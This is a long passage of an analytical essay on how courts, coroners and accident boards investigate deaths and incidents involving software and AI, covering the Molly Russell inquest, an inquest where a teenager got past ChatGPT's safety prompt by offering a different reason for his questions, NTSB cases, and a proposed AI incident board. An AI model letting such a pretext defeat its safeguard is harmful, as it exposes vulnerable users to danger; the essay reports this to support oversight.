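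Even then, the general answer covers only part of each claim. One patient had tablets at home, another had a stroke caused by bleeding, and a third had a pharmacist who noticed the cancellation and ignored it. The autism claims also differed from one another. The government agreed to compensate one girl, Hannah Poling, after accepting that vaccines had aggravated a rare disorder in how her cells produce energy, which left her with some features of autism. It did not concede that vaccines cause autism. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2010), which generally sides with manufacturers, noted that even the appeals court's decision against Michelle Cedillo depended on the facts of her case.

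The lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm would be harder to resolve this way. Many of them concern GPT-4o, but OpenAI updated that model repeatedly, including an April 2025 update that made it excessively flattering, so people who used it months apart may have been talking to different versions. A test case could establish how the company tested a particular version and what its staff knew, but not whether the person in another case would have come to harm without using the model.

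How much test cases reveal about the remaining claims also depends on who picks them. The autism families' own lawyers chose theirs, presumably from among the stronger claims, so losing them suggested that the other claims were weak too. The government's victories would have meant much less if it had chosen weak cases itself. In an ordinary lawsuit, a company can also influence the selection by settling the test cases it expects to lose. It has a strong reason to, because American courts can sometimes hold a defendant to a finding from an earlier trial that it lost, but generally can't hold a new claimant to a finding from a trial in which she took no part. A judge can draw the test cases at random but can't stop the parties from settling them before trial.

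## Coroners' inquests

A company can't prevent an inquest's findings by settling, as it can in a lawsuit. Coroners are independent judicial officers who investigate certain deaths, and in England and Wales they must do so whether or not anybody makes a claim. The inquest is the hearing, normally in public, that establishes who died, and when, where and how.

### How an inquest works

The UK's *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* requires a coroner to investigate a death if there is reason to suspect that it was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that it happened in custody. The investigation must include an inquest unless a post-mortem examination reveals the cause first and the coroner sees no need to continue. The coroner can't stop early if the death may have been violent or unnatural.

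If the pharmacy patient had lived in England, her doctors might have seen no reason to call a coroner, because a stroke is a natural cause of death. But the Court of Appeal held in 2001 that a death from natural causes may be legally "unnatural" if a human failing contributed to it. That case concerned Laura Touche, who died of a brain haemorrhage in 1999, soon after giving birth to twins in a hospital that had not properly monitored her blood pressure. The coroner refused to hold an inquest, and her husband had to go to court to get one. The pharmacy patient's daughter would therefore have good grounds to ask for an inquest, but somebody would have to tell the coroner about the missing tablets.

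"How" is usually the hardest of the four questions. In an ordinary inquest it means "by what means". Neither the coroner nor a jury may give an opinion on anything beyond the four questions and the details needed to register the death. The conclusion may not appear to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. A coroner could therefore record the pharmacy's dropped approval step but not call it negligent. If prosecutors charge someone with homicide over the death, the coroner normally suspends the investigation until the criminal case ends.

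An inquest must also establish "in what circumstances" the person died if the state may have breached its duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Albion Chambers' *Establishing the Article 2 duty in inquests arguably* (2025), a credible suggestion of a breach is enough, and the coroner never has to decide whether there was one. This wider question would probably apply if the agent had worked in a prison pharmacy, but probably not if a private shop had made a single mistake. In practice, coroners have considerable discretion over how far to look, even in an ordinary inquest.

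Coroners usually sit without a jury. A jury of seven to eleven people is compulsory for certain deaths in custody, deaths caused by police officers on duty, and deaths from accidents, poisonings or diseases that must by law be reported to the authorities. A coroner can also call a jury for another good reason. The jury must be unanimous, unless it has deliberated for a reasonable time and only one or two members disagree.

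The family doesn't have to prove anything. Close relatives are "interested persons", and so is anyone who may have contributed to the death, which would probably include the pharmacy and the vendor. Hill Dickinson's *Interested Persons and the 2025 Chief Coroner's Guidance for Coroners* explains that interested persons can see the relevant evidence, question witnesses (usually through a lawyer) and argue about what the inquest should cover.

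Coroners also ask whether something probably made a more than minimal contribution to the death, rather than applying the "but-for" test. The answer can be yes even if the person might have died anyway. This test would help in the pharmacy case if the patient's high blood pressure and the missed tablets both played a part. However, English courts have warned coroners that a statistic about a group does not by itself prove what happened to one member of it. The 60% from the earlier stroke calculation would therefore need support from a doctor who had studied this patient's scan.

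### What a coroner can demand

The coroner can order a person to testify, write a statement, hand over documents, or produce any other relevant thing "for inspection, examination or testing". The last power plainly covers a phone. It is less clear whether the coroner could use it to make a vendor let an expert rerun its agent, because access to a model is not obviously a "thing".

The recipient of a coroner's notice can object that the demand is unreasonable, in which case the coroner must weigh the public interest in obtaining the information. A coroner also can't demand anything that a civil court could not. The Act includes a power to search premises and seize evidence, but that power has never come into force. The fine for ignoring a notice without a good reason would hardly affect an AI company, since it is at most £1,000, according to vLex's *Coronial Castigation*.

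If the investigation reveals a risk of further deaths and the coroner thinks somebody should act, she must send a prevention of future deaths report to whoever may have the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to say in writing what it has done or will do, and when, or why it plans to do nothing.

In Scotland, a public prosecutor called the procurator fiscal investigates. A judge then holds a fatal accident inquiry, which also considers what reasonable precautions might have prevented the death. In Victoria, Australia, coroners can call on a specialist unit that looks for patterns across deaths. Such a unit would be useful if the same agent cancelled refills in several towns. Public bodies in Victoria must answer a coroner's recommendations within three months.

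### The Molly Russell inquest

The best-known inquest into the effects of software concerned Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London who killed herself in November 2017. It opened the following month but did not finish until September 30, 2022. Much of the work before the hearing was to find out what she had seen on social media.

#### Two years of requests to Meta

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, gave the family its records promptly and all at once. The records showed each post Molly had seen, when she saw it, and whether she had saved, enlarged or just paused on it. Meta, which owns Instagram, was much slower, according to *A family's battle against the tech giants* (Varney, 2022), by the family's solicitor, Merry Varney. Meta's first batch reached her the night before a hearing in September 2020 and covered only posts that Molly had liked, saved or shared. *Pre-inquest reviews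 into the death of Molly Russell*, by Varney's firm, Leigh Day, describes "enormous" spreadsheets, links to private or deactivated profiles, and redacted content.

In February 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, ordered Meta to disclose what its algorithms had shown Molly or how they had selected it. He also asked for the company's research and for posts from private accounts. Meta had argued that data protection law prevented disclosure. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022) reports that Meta produced the equivalent of 36,000 pages in March, and that Walker had to postpone the hearing planned for April. More than 1,200 further posts arrived on August 23, less than a month before the inquest began. They included some of the most disturbing videos the court later saw.

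Meta's barrister said it was "quite wrong" to suggest that the company had failed to provide the data. She said the work was laborious and that Meta had to consider the privacy of other children whose accounts Molly might have engaged with, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell's father slams Facebook's 'shameful' evidence 'dump' after inquest delay*. The privacy problem was real, but Meta eventually solved it by redacting the material, which it could presumably have done earlier.

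Varney went through thousands of links herself and repeatedly pressed Meta for more, although an inquest is meant to spare the family the work of gathering evidence. A family without a lawyer might have accepted the first spreadsheet.

#### What the data showed

In her last six months, Molly liked, saved or shared 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 (about 13%, or 11 to 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. She also engaged with Pinterest posts more than 15,000 times, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Five-year wait ends for Molly Russell's family as inquest set to begin* (2022).

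The 13% covers only posts she reacted to, because Meta never disclosed the posts she viewed without reacting. The share of such material in everything Instagram showed her was higher if she reacted to it less readily than to other posts, and lower if she reacted to it more readily. The average also doesn't show how the posts were spread over time. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms sometimes led to "binge periods", in which a user received a run of images, videos and text, some of it unrequested.

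#### What the companies told the coroner

9to5Mac (2022) reported that Walker required executives from both companies to give evidence. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. The family's barrister showed him emails that Pinterest had sent Molly, one of which recommended "10 depression pins you might like".

Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing policy, defended Instagram. She thought it was "safe for people to be able to express themselves" and described some of the posts as cries for help. She denied that Instagram had treated children as guinea pigs in 2016, when it began using an algorithm to rank what each user saw. But she accepted that Molly had seen some posts that broke Instagram's rules, and apologised for that, according to Fortune (2022).

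The coroner's expert, child psychiatrist Navin Venugopal, said the material had probably put Molly at risk and would have made her feel more hopeless, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a daily account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded. He told the court he had slept badly for weeks after viewing the material. A psychiatrist could not explain how the software selected the posts, so Walker seems to have depended largely on what the companies disclosed about that.

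#### The conclusion

Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, he wrote that the material probably harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Some of it romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged young people from talking to anyone who might help.

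Walker's conclusion named no company, and he could not lawfully have decided that one was liable. Molly's family nevertheless said afterwards that the inquest had, for the first time, formally held technology platforms responsible for a child's death. Walker also did not find that Molly would have lived without Instagram and Pinterest. The coroner's test of causation did not require him to decide this, but that question would probably have been the main dispute in a claim for damages.

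Still, the coroner explained more than the jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. He described what the algorithms did, which kinds of content they supplied and how that content probably affected a girl who was already ill. The family's barrister had asked for detailed findings because of the public interest in the case, though a one-line conclusion would have met the legal minimum.

#### The report and the replies

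Two weeks later, Walker sent a prevention report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. It raised six concerns:

- the platforms did not separate adults from children;
- they did not check users' ages when they signed up;
- they did not tailor content to a user's age;
- they used algorithms to supply content together with advertisements;
- parents could not see or control what their children viewed;
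- parents could not link a child's account to their own to monitor it.

Walker recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new laws, and suggested that the companies need not wait for either. Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022), the official page for the report, includes replies from the government and all four companies. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Molly's father, Ian Russell, called the social media companies' response "underwhelming and unsurprising".

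Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, giving the communications regulator, Ofcom, power over online platforms. The bill was already before Parliament when Molly's inquest ended, so the inquest was not responsible for the whole Act. Its influence is clearer in the part on coroners' access to evidence.

### New powers to obtain a child's data

Section 101 of the Online Safety Act lets coroners investigating a child's death ask Ofcom to get evidence from technology companies. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigned for this power, said that coroners could not get all the relevant evidence without it. Bevan Brittan's *Coronial investigative powers social media and the death of a child* explains that Ofcom can require a regulated service to disclose what content the child saw, how the child came to see it, how the child interacted with it, and what the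 child posted. How the child came to see the content covers the kind of information about algorithms that Walker had to order Meta to disclose.

Some platforms delete inactive accounts, so the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a way to preserve the data of children who have died. Since September 30, 2025, when a coroner gives Ofcom certain details about a child's death, Ofcom must order the relevant services to keep the child's data, according to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025). The coroner still has to request the data separately.

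The coroner also has to think to make the request. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) is meant to remove this weakness by making the request almost automatic. Coroners will have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless the death requires no investigation or they are satisfied that the child's online activity is irrelevant. Most of this section of the Act had not come into force by July 2026. When it does, a notice for a coroner in England and Wales will last six months instead of a year.

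Kidron objected during the bill's passage that the exception for irrelevant data was too broad. The worry is reasonable, because a coroner may have to decide within days, before anyone has examined the child's phone. An amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) proposed that police treat online harm as a "primary line of enquiry" whenever a child dies.

#### Do the powers reach chatbots, adults and foreign companies?

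Lawmakers designed these powers with social media in mind. A chatbot conversation fits the wording of section 101 quite well, since the chatbot's replies are content the child saw and the child's messages are content the child produced. It is less clear whether Ofcom regulates the service. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services that let users share content with one another and services that search the web. A chatbot that does either is probably covered, but a private conversation with one that does neither may not be.

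According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, Ofcom considers AI-generated content highly likely to fall within the Act, but in early 2026 the technology secretary was concerned enough about gaps to say that the law might need to change. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make new rules about illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI in serious offences, but these rules would not necessarily help a coroner obtain chat logs. Ministers also plan to specify which kinds of service will automatically receive preservation notices, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). Chatbots would be an obvious kind to include.

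The scheme does not cover adults. If a 19-year-old dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the coroner has only the ordinary powers, the person's phone, and whatever the company chooses to provide.

| Who died | Can the coroner demand records directly? | Can Ofcom obtain them for the coroner? |
|---|---|---|
| A child who used social media | Yes, from companies within reach of the English courts | Yes |
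| A child who used a chatbot | The same | Yes, if Ofcom regulates the chatbot |
| An adult who used a chatbot | The same | No |
| An adult whose refill a pharmacy's agent cancelled | Yes, from the pharmacy; from the vendor only if it is within reach | No |

A coroner generally can't compel a witness or a company abroad. Evidence from other countries has to be arranged case by case, and Capsticks' *The New Chief Coroner's Guidance for Coroners on the Bench* notes that there is no list of countries from which witnesses can testify. Ofcom is in a stronger position because the Online Safety Act applies to foreign services with enough links to the UK. Ofcom can fine a company that ignores its demands up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A large company with British customers has good reason to comply, but one with no staff or assets in Britain may not. In 2025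 the American forum 4chan refused to pay an Ofcom fine for ignoring requests for information.

These powers were written to obtain a record of what the child saw and did, so even full use of them would leave gaps in a forensic investigation of the model. Ofcom might argue that a chatbot's system prompt and filter decisions help explain how the child came to see a reply, but nothing in section 101 clearly permits a coroner to rerun the model.

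### An inquest with ChatGPT logs

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, killed himself in May 2025. At his inquest in Winchester in March 2026, the court heard that he had asked ChatGPT about methods of suicide a few hours before he died, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026).

The evidence came from a police examination of the teenager's phone. Particle's *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* reports that, according to a detective's evidence to the court, the chatbot had prompted the teenager to seek help, but he got past this by giving another reason for his questions. His parents had not known that he was struggling. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, recorded a conclusion of suicide. He said that ChatGPT seemed to show some concern about the questions but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation", according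 to Patient Safety Learning (2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have given evidence, though it said it was updating ChatGPT to recognise distress better and direct people to support. The inquest could therefore establish what the chatbot wrote, but not why its safeguard failed. Only OpenAI could supply the fuller logs or say how often the same excuse had got other people past the safeguard. A coroner could have asked it to, as Molly's coroner asked Meta and Pinterest.

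Wilkinson said he was concerned about the effect of AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. This is hard to reconcile with the law on prevention reports. A coroner who thinks somebody should act to reduce a risk of further deaths must write to a person or organisation that may be able to do so, even if the problem is large or the recipient is abroad. Walker wrote to American companies and the British government about a problem at least as large. A letter from Wilkinson would have obliged OpenAI to explain in writing what it intended to change, though he may have doubted that it would achieve much.

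The difference between the two inquests probably has a lot to do with resources. Molly's took almost five years, with barristers for the family and for Meta, a court-appointed psychiatrist and two weeks of hearings. Local councils pay for coroners' courts, which handle everything from road accidents to hospital deaths and have few staff who could question an AI company about its filters. The Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the coroner system, has issued guidance on appointing experts and hearing several of them together. A coroner could use it to bring in a specialist in model forensics if she recognised the need and had the money.

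### What happens to a coroner's warnings

Coroners issued 550 prevention reports in 2023, up from 418 the year before (Prager and Smith, *Prevention of Future Death Reports*, 2025). The law obliges recipients to reply but sets no penalty if they don't. Since January 2025, the Chief Coroner has therefore published a list of those who fail to reply, which she called a "badge of dishonour". The judiciary updates it every six months (Clyde & Co, *Prevention of Future Death reports*, 2026).

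The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, found that 1,495 Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) reports (28%) had received no response and another 741 (14%) only partial responses, according to Patient Safety Learning. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* puts the share without a response at 62% for deaths linked to pregnancy and childbirth. Bevan Brittan's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) reports* gives a lower figure from the Chief Coroner's statistics, 46 reports or 15%. That percentage implies a total of only about 300 reports, while the tracker counts more than 5,000. The two figures therefore cover different sets of reports, and the gap between them doesn't show that the public list has improved response rates.

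Requiring only a reply is also a low standard, because a recipient comes off the list of non-responders as soon as it responds, even if it refuses to change anything. The coroner has no power to comment on whether the response is adequate, and nobody in government routinely checks whether organisations do what they promised. Accident boards can't force anyone to accept their recommendations either.

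The Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) shows that coroners' warnings can accumulate without solving a problem. It identifies 40 prevention reports that raised concerns about online suicide forums, a particular poison, or both. Each coroner had investigated one death and written to whoever seemed able to help. The charity wants a national body to follow up such reports.

A coroner might establish that the pharmacy's agent cancelled the refill, that no pharmacist checked it, and that the missed tablets contributed to the death, all without the family having to sue. She could warn the vendor, which would have 56 days to promise a repair. But if the vendor changed nothing, she could do little more than publish its reply or report that it had failed to send one. And if another patient had a stroke after a cancelled refill and survived with severe disabilities, no coroner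 would investigate, because nobody had died.

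## Accident investigation boards

Unlike a coroner, an accident board can investigate when nobody has died. On January 5, 2024, a panel the size of a door blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 near Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 17 months on the case. It found that the four bolts meant to secure the panel were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

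Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, then made it independent in 1974. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent another, but it can't regulate a company or take enforcement action. It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and had 416 employees in September 2025.

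### From the accident to the report

An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge of them. For a lawsuit, the duty to preserve evidence starts only when somebody can foresee a claim.

The board sends a team under an investigator-in-charge, with separate groups for subjects such as structures, maintenance records and human performance. Investigators can enter premises, test wreckage and copy records. The board can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas.

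In the Alaska case, a Portland teacher found the panel in his garden. The bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused as the panel tore free, and a photograph Boeing staff had shared during repairs at the factory showed the panel closed with bolts missing. Investigators needed this evidence because many records were gone. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. Boeing could not find paperwork on the panel's removal, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage of the work.

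The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month that gives the basic facts but not the cause. Later it opens a public docket, an online file that can include interview transcripts, photographs, test results and the investigators' factual reports. Even small cases have a docket. The NTSB's *Contact of Bulk Carrier American Mariner with Munuscong Channel Junction Light* (2025), about a ship that hit a navigation light in Michigan, directs readers to its docket. In a major case the board may also question witnesses in public. Its hearing on the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, took 33 hours over three days.

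Staff then draft the final report, and in major cases the board members debate and vote on it in public. The report contains findings (including what investigators ruled out), a statement of probable cause, and recommendations. For the Alaska flight, the board gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and also criticised the aviation regulator's oversight. It did not establish which workers had left out the bolts, which a prosecutor would have needed to know, but it could still recommend better factory procedures.

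The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. The transport secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department, but may refuse them. The board can also issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends. Recipients have 30 days to respond to these, as the NTSB explained after a school bus crash in Texas. It issued some within two months of the Washington collision, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. A board for AI would depend heavily on urgent recommendations, since other copies of a faulty agent would keep running during the investigation.

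### Manufacturers as parties

The board can't employ specialists in every aircraft, train and car, so it borrows them from the companies under investigation. Under this "party system", it invites organisations that can supply technical experts and whose products, staff or activities were involved in the accident. These experts join the working groups and see the facts as they emerge. A party can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and only the board members vote. Lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants can't take part. Bereaved families receive briefings but don't join the working groups.

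Parties must not release information about an investigation without permission. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed the Alaska Airlines accident with journalists, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing, but let it remain a party. The board had gone further in 2018, when it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California.

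A more serious problem is that a company helping to explain an accident may later have to pay for it. On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The board concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Air-conditioning equipment under the tank had helped heat the fuel. Boeing had studied this kind of heating in a military version of the 747 in 1980, but did not give investigators the study until 1999.

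Boeing said this was unintentional. The episode still shows a weakness in the board's powers. The board could not subpoena a study it had never heard of, so for almost three years it depended on Boeing to recognise that the study was relevant and hand it over.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reviewed the board's aviation work at the board's request and published its full report in 2000. RAND found that the board could not do without the parties' expertise, but that parties facing lawsuits had an inherent conflict of interest. It also found the board's staff overworked and undertrained. It recommended that the board keep the party system, use more independent experts from universities and government laboratories, and stop reducing complicated accidents to a brief statement of probable cause.

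Parties check one another to some extent. An airline has a reason to point out a design fault, and the manufacturer has a reason to point out bad maintenance. In the pharmacy case, the pharmacy, the vendor and the model developer would have similar reasons to expose each other's mistakes. But all three might be content to blame the insurer's message, and nobody in the working groups would represent the patient. The developer might also be the only party able to run the model. If the developer chose the edits and reported the counts, the board would be relying on the developer much as it relied on Boeing. The board's own staff should do the reruns, on the developer's premises if necessary.

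### The bargain over use in court

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty behind most rules on international flying, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. It adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." It also recommends that countries keep any proceedings about blame separate from the investigation.

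The NTSB's regulations also exclude blame, but US law requires the board to state a probable cause. When the board names a company's "failure" as the cause, most readers will take it as blame. Australia's transport safety board instead lists contributing factors, which sounds less like a verdict.

A US statute bars the use of any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations apply this bar to the report containing its conclusions, but not to investigators' factual reports.

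| Material | Can a claimant use it in a US damages suit? |
|---|---|
| The board's final report, with its findings and probable cause | No |
| Investigators' factual reports | Yes, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence |
| An investigator's testimony | Facts only, normally in a deposition before trial |
| Cockpit voice recording | Only if a judge decides that a fair trial requires it, with limits on who may hear it |
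| The company's own documents and data | Yes, through discovery |

The main argument for the bar is that it makes witnesses more candid. If the board's conclusions could decide a lawsuit, companies would treat every interview as part of that lawsuit, and engineers would say as little as possible. Defendants have no right to cross-examine the board about its conclusions, and the bar also protects them from jurors who might treat a federal agency's opinion as final.

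But barring the board's report from evidence probably produces less candour than defenders of the rule hope, because a company with a damaging document fears the document itself and the rule covers only the board's opinion of it. Families could have demanded Boeing's 1980 study through discovery whether or not the board's report was admissible.

American law protects the board's conclusions better than it protects the witnesses whose candour the board needs. Under Annex 13, countries are to reserve witness statements and cockpit recordings for the safety investigation unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more, but the NTSB often publishes interview transcripts in its docket.

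In England, by contrast, the Court of Appeal let a family rely on a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a case about a passenger's death in a vintage biplane. The government had argued that admitting the report would discourage witnesses, but the court left the trial judge to decide how much weight it deserved. Nobody seems to have measured whether witnesses became less candid afterwards. Admitting such a report carries less risk in England because a judge would normally hear the claim without a jury.

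The American rule puts victims' families at a disadvantage. The board may have the best account of the accident, but the family still has to hire experts to establish the cause again, while the manufacturer's engineers have spent months taking part in the investigation. The family's experts can use the board's factual reports to work out where to look, but the reports may arrive late. Texas, for example, generally allows two years to sue over a death, and a major investigation can last that long.

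The line between fact and opinion would be hard to draw for an AI agent. Suppose a board reran the pharmacy agent with and without the insurer's message. The board's counts of cancellations would belong in a factual report, which the family could show a jury. Its conclusion that the message was probably necessary for the cancellation would be analysis, which is inadmissible. The family would lose little, because its own expert could draw the same conclusion from the counts. It would lose more if the board had reached its conclusion by weighing many ambiguous passages in the agent's written reasoning.

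### Automated cars and boats in 2026

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, was on, according to Fortune (2026). The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that he had engaged the software but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

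Tesla had already released the same information four days after the crash, according to the local news site Covering Katy. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the software was not engaged at the time, as Transport Topics (2026) reported. The board announced its investigation on June 24 and made Tesla a party. Tesla therefore probably gave the public its version before the investigation's confidentiality rules applied to it.

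The report gives no probable cause, though Fortune took it to suggest that the software was not to blame. The report also doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, what the car did just before, or whether a car should allow full acceleration on a 30-mile-per-hour street that ends at a junction. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* was also pressing the accelerator, and the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. In the Katy case, prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing both him and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

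Early accounts of such crashes can be badly wrong. After two men died in a Tesla near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) tested a similar car on the same road and found that its automatic steering would not switch on there. The board later concluded that the car's owner had been driving drunk and too fast. The test resembles rerunning an AI model, although two copies of a model are more alike than two cars.

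The NTSB is investigating near misses in Austin, Texas. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on January 12, 2026. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

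The remote assistant plainly made a mistake, but the board still has to establish why the car needed help, what the assistant could see, and why the car had no safeguard against a wrong answer. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after earlier incidents. The board has since added a March 25 incident to the investigation, according to the radio station Talk1370 (2026).

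Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The road safety regulator, which can order recalls, did not wait for it and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The board is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out quickly from between stopped cars. She had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) states that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked. Waymo says the car had slowed to below 6 miles per hour when it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The preliminary report does not give the impact speed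 or when the car detected her, and the board will need both to judge Waymo's claim.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has completed one investigation of an automated system, an uncrewed research boat belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The boat collided with a motorboat on Lake Erie in August 2024, causing one minor injury. The board's remit includes any marine accident between a public and a private vessel, however minor. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings, published in October 2026. Only about a foot of the hull showed above the water. The boat could return to a set position when it drifted but could not avoid other vessels, and the remote pilot on shore was monitoring it only passively.

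The board made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to set national standards, NOAA to match its monitoring to what each vessel can do on its own, and the manufacturer to make the boat easier to see. The advice to NOAA would also apply to the pharmacy, which let an agent cancel prescriptions without arranging for anyone to check the cancellations.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for separate inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. They can enter premises and obtain evidence, and their purpose is to reduce risk without establishing blame. The government expects to bring the full Act into force in 2027. The inspectors' remit would not cover a crash like the one in Katy, because Tesla's software there required a human driver to remain responsible.

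### Proposals for an AI incident board

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the NTSB. The closest thing the United States has tried is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. Its members were senior officials and experts from private companies, who kept their other jobs, and the board could not subpoena anyone.

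In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft for a breach in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft had published a theory about how the hackers got the key, then found no evidence for it, but corrected its public account only after the board questioned it repeatedly. Voluntary cooperation can therefore work, at least with companies that sell a lot of software to the government.

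The board's independence proved much weaker. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telephone companies, and they never finished the review. No statute protected them from dismissal, though even statutory protection is no guarantee. The law lets a president remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

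An AI board would need a rule for which incidents to investigate. Legislators have struggled to define which ones companies should report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft federal Great American AI Act would not require actual harm for an event to count as a "critical safety incident", but it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer.

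A high threshold would exclude most of the incidents a board could learn from. The July text of a different bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A board with that threshold would never investigate the pharmacy or the Hugging Face break-in. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident but only selected road crashes. AI incidents are more like road crashes, because most are small and there are too many to investigate them all. A sensible rule might cover every death in which an AI system plausibly played a part, selected near misses, and a random sample of minor incidents, so that the board does not study only famous cases.

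As soon as the board receives notice of an incident, it should be able to require the developer to keep the exact model version and every company involved to keep its logs. The board would also need explicit authority to make its own edits and run the model with them, much as aviation investigators test wreckage. A public docket would need more care than in aviation, because a transcript may contain medical records or a hidden instruction that other people could copy. The board could withhold such an instruction until developers had fixed the weakness it exploits.

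Staffing would limit what an AI accident board could do. The NTSB can open about three domestic cases a year per employee because most of those cases are small aviation accidents. If an AI case occupied eight investigators for six months (an invented figure), it would take four years of staff time, and a hundred investigators could complete about 25 cases a year. Because experts in model forensics are scarce, the board would probably have to borrow some from developers, which would create the same conflict of interest that RAND found in aviation. Borrowing them from a developer whose model was not involved could reduce the problem, though a competitor would have its own interests.

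The board should also be independent of the regulator, because the regulator's decisions may have contributed to the incident. That was a good reason to take the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator. England's healthcare board, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, could in principle have investigated the pharmacy case there. But in 2025 the government announced that it would move the board's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates healthcare providers.

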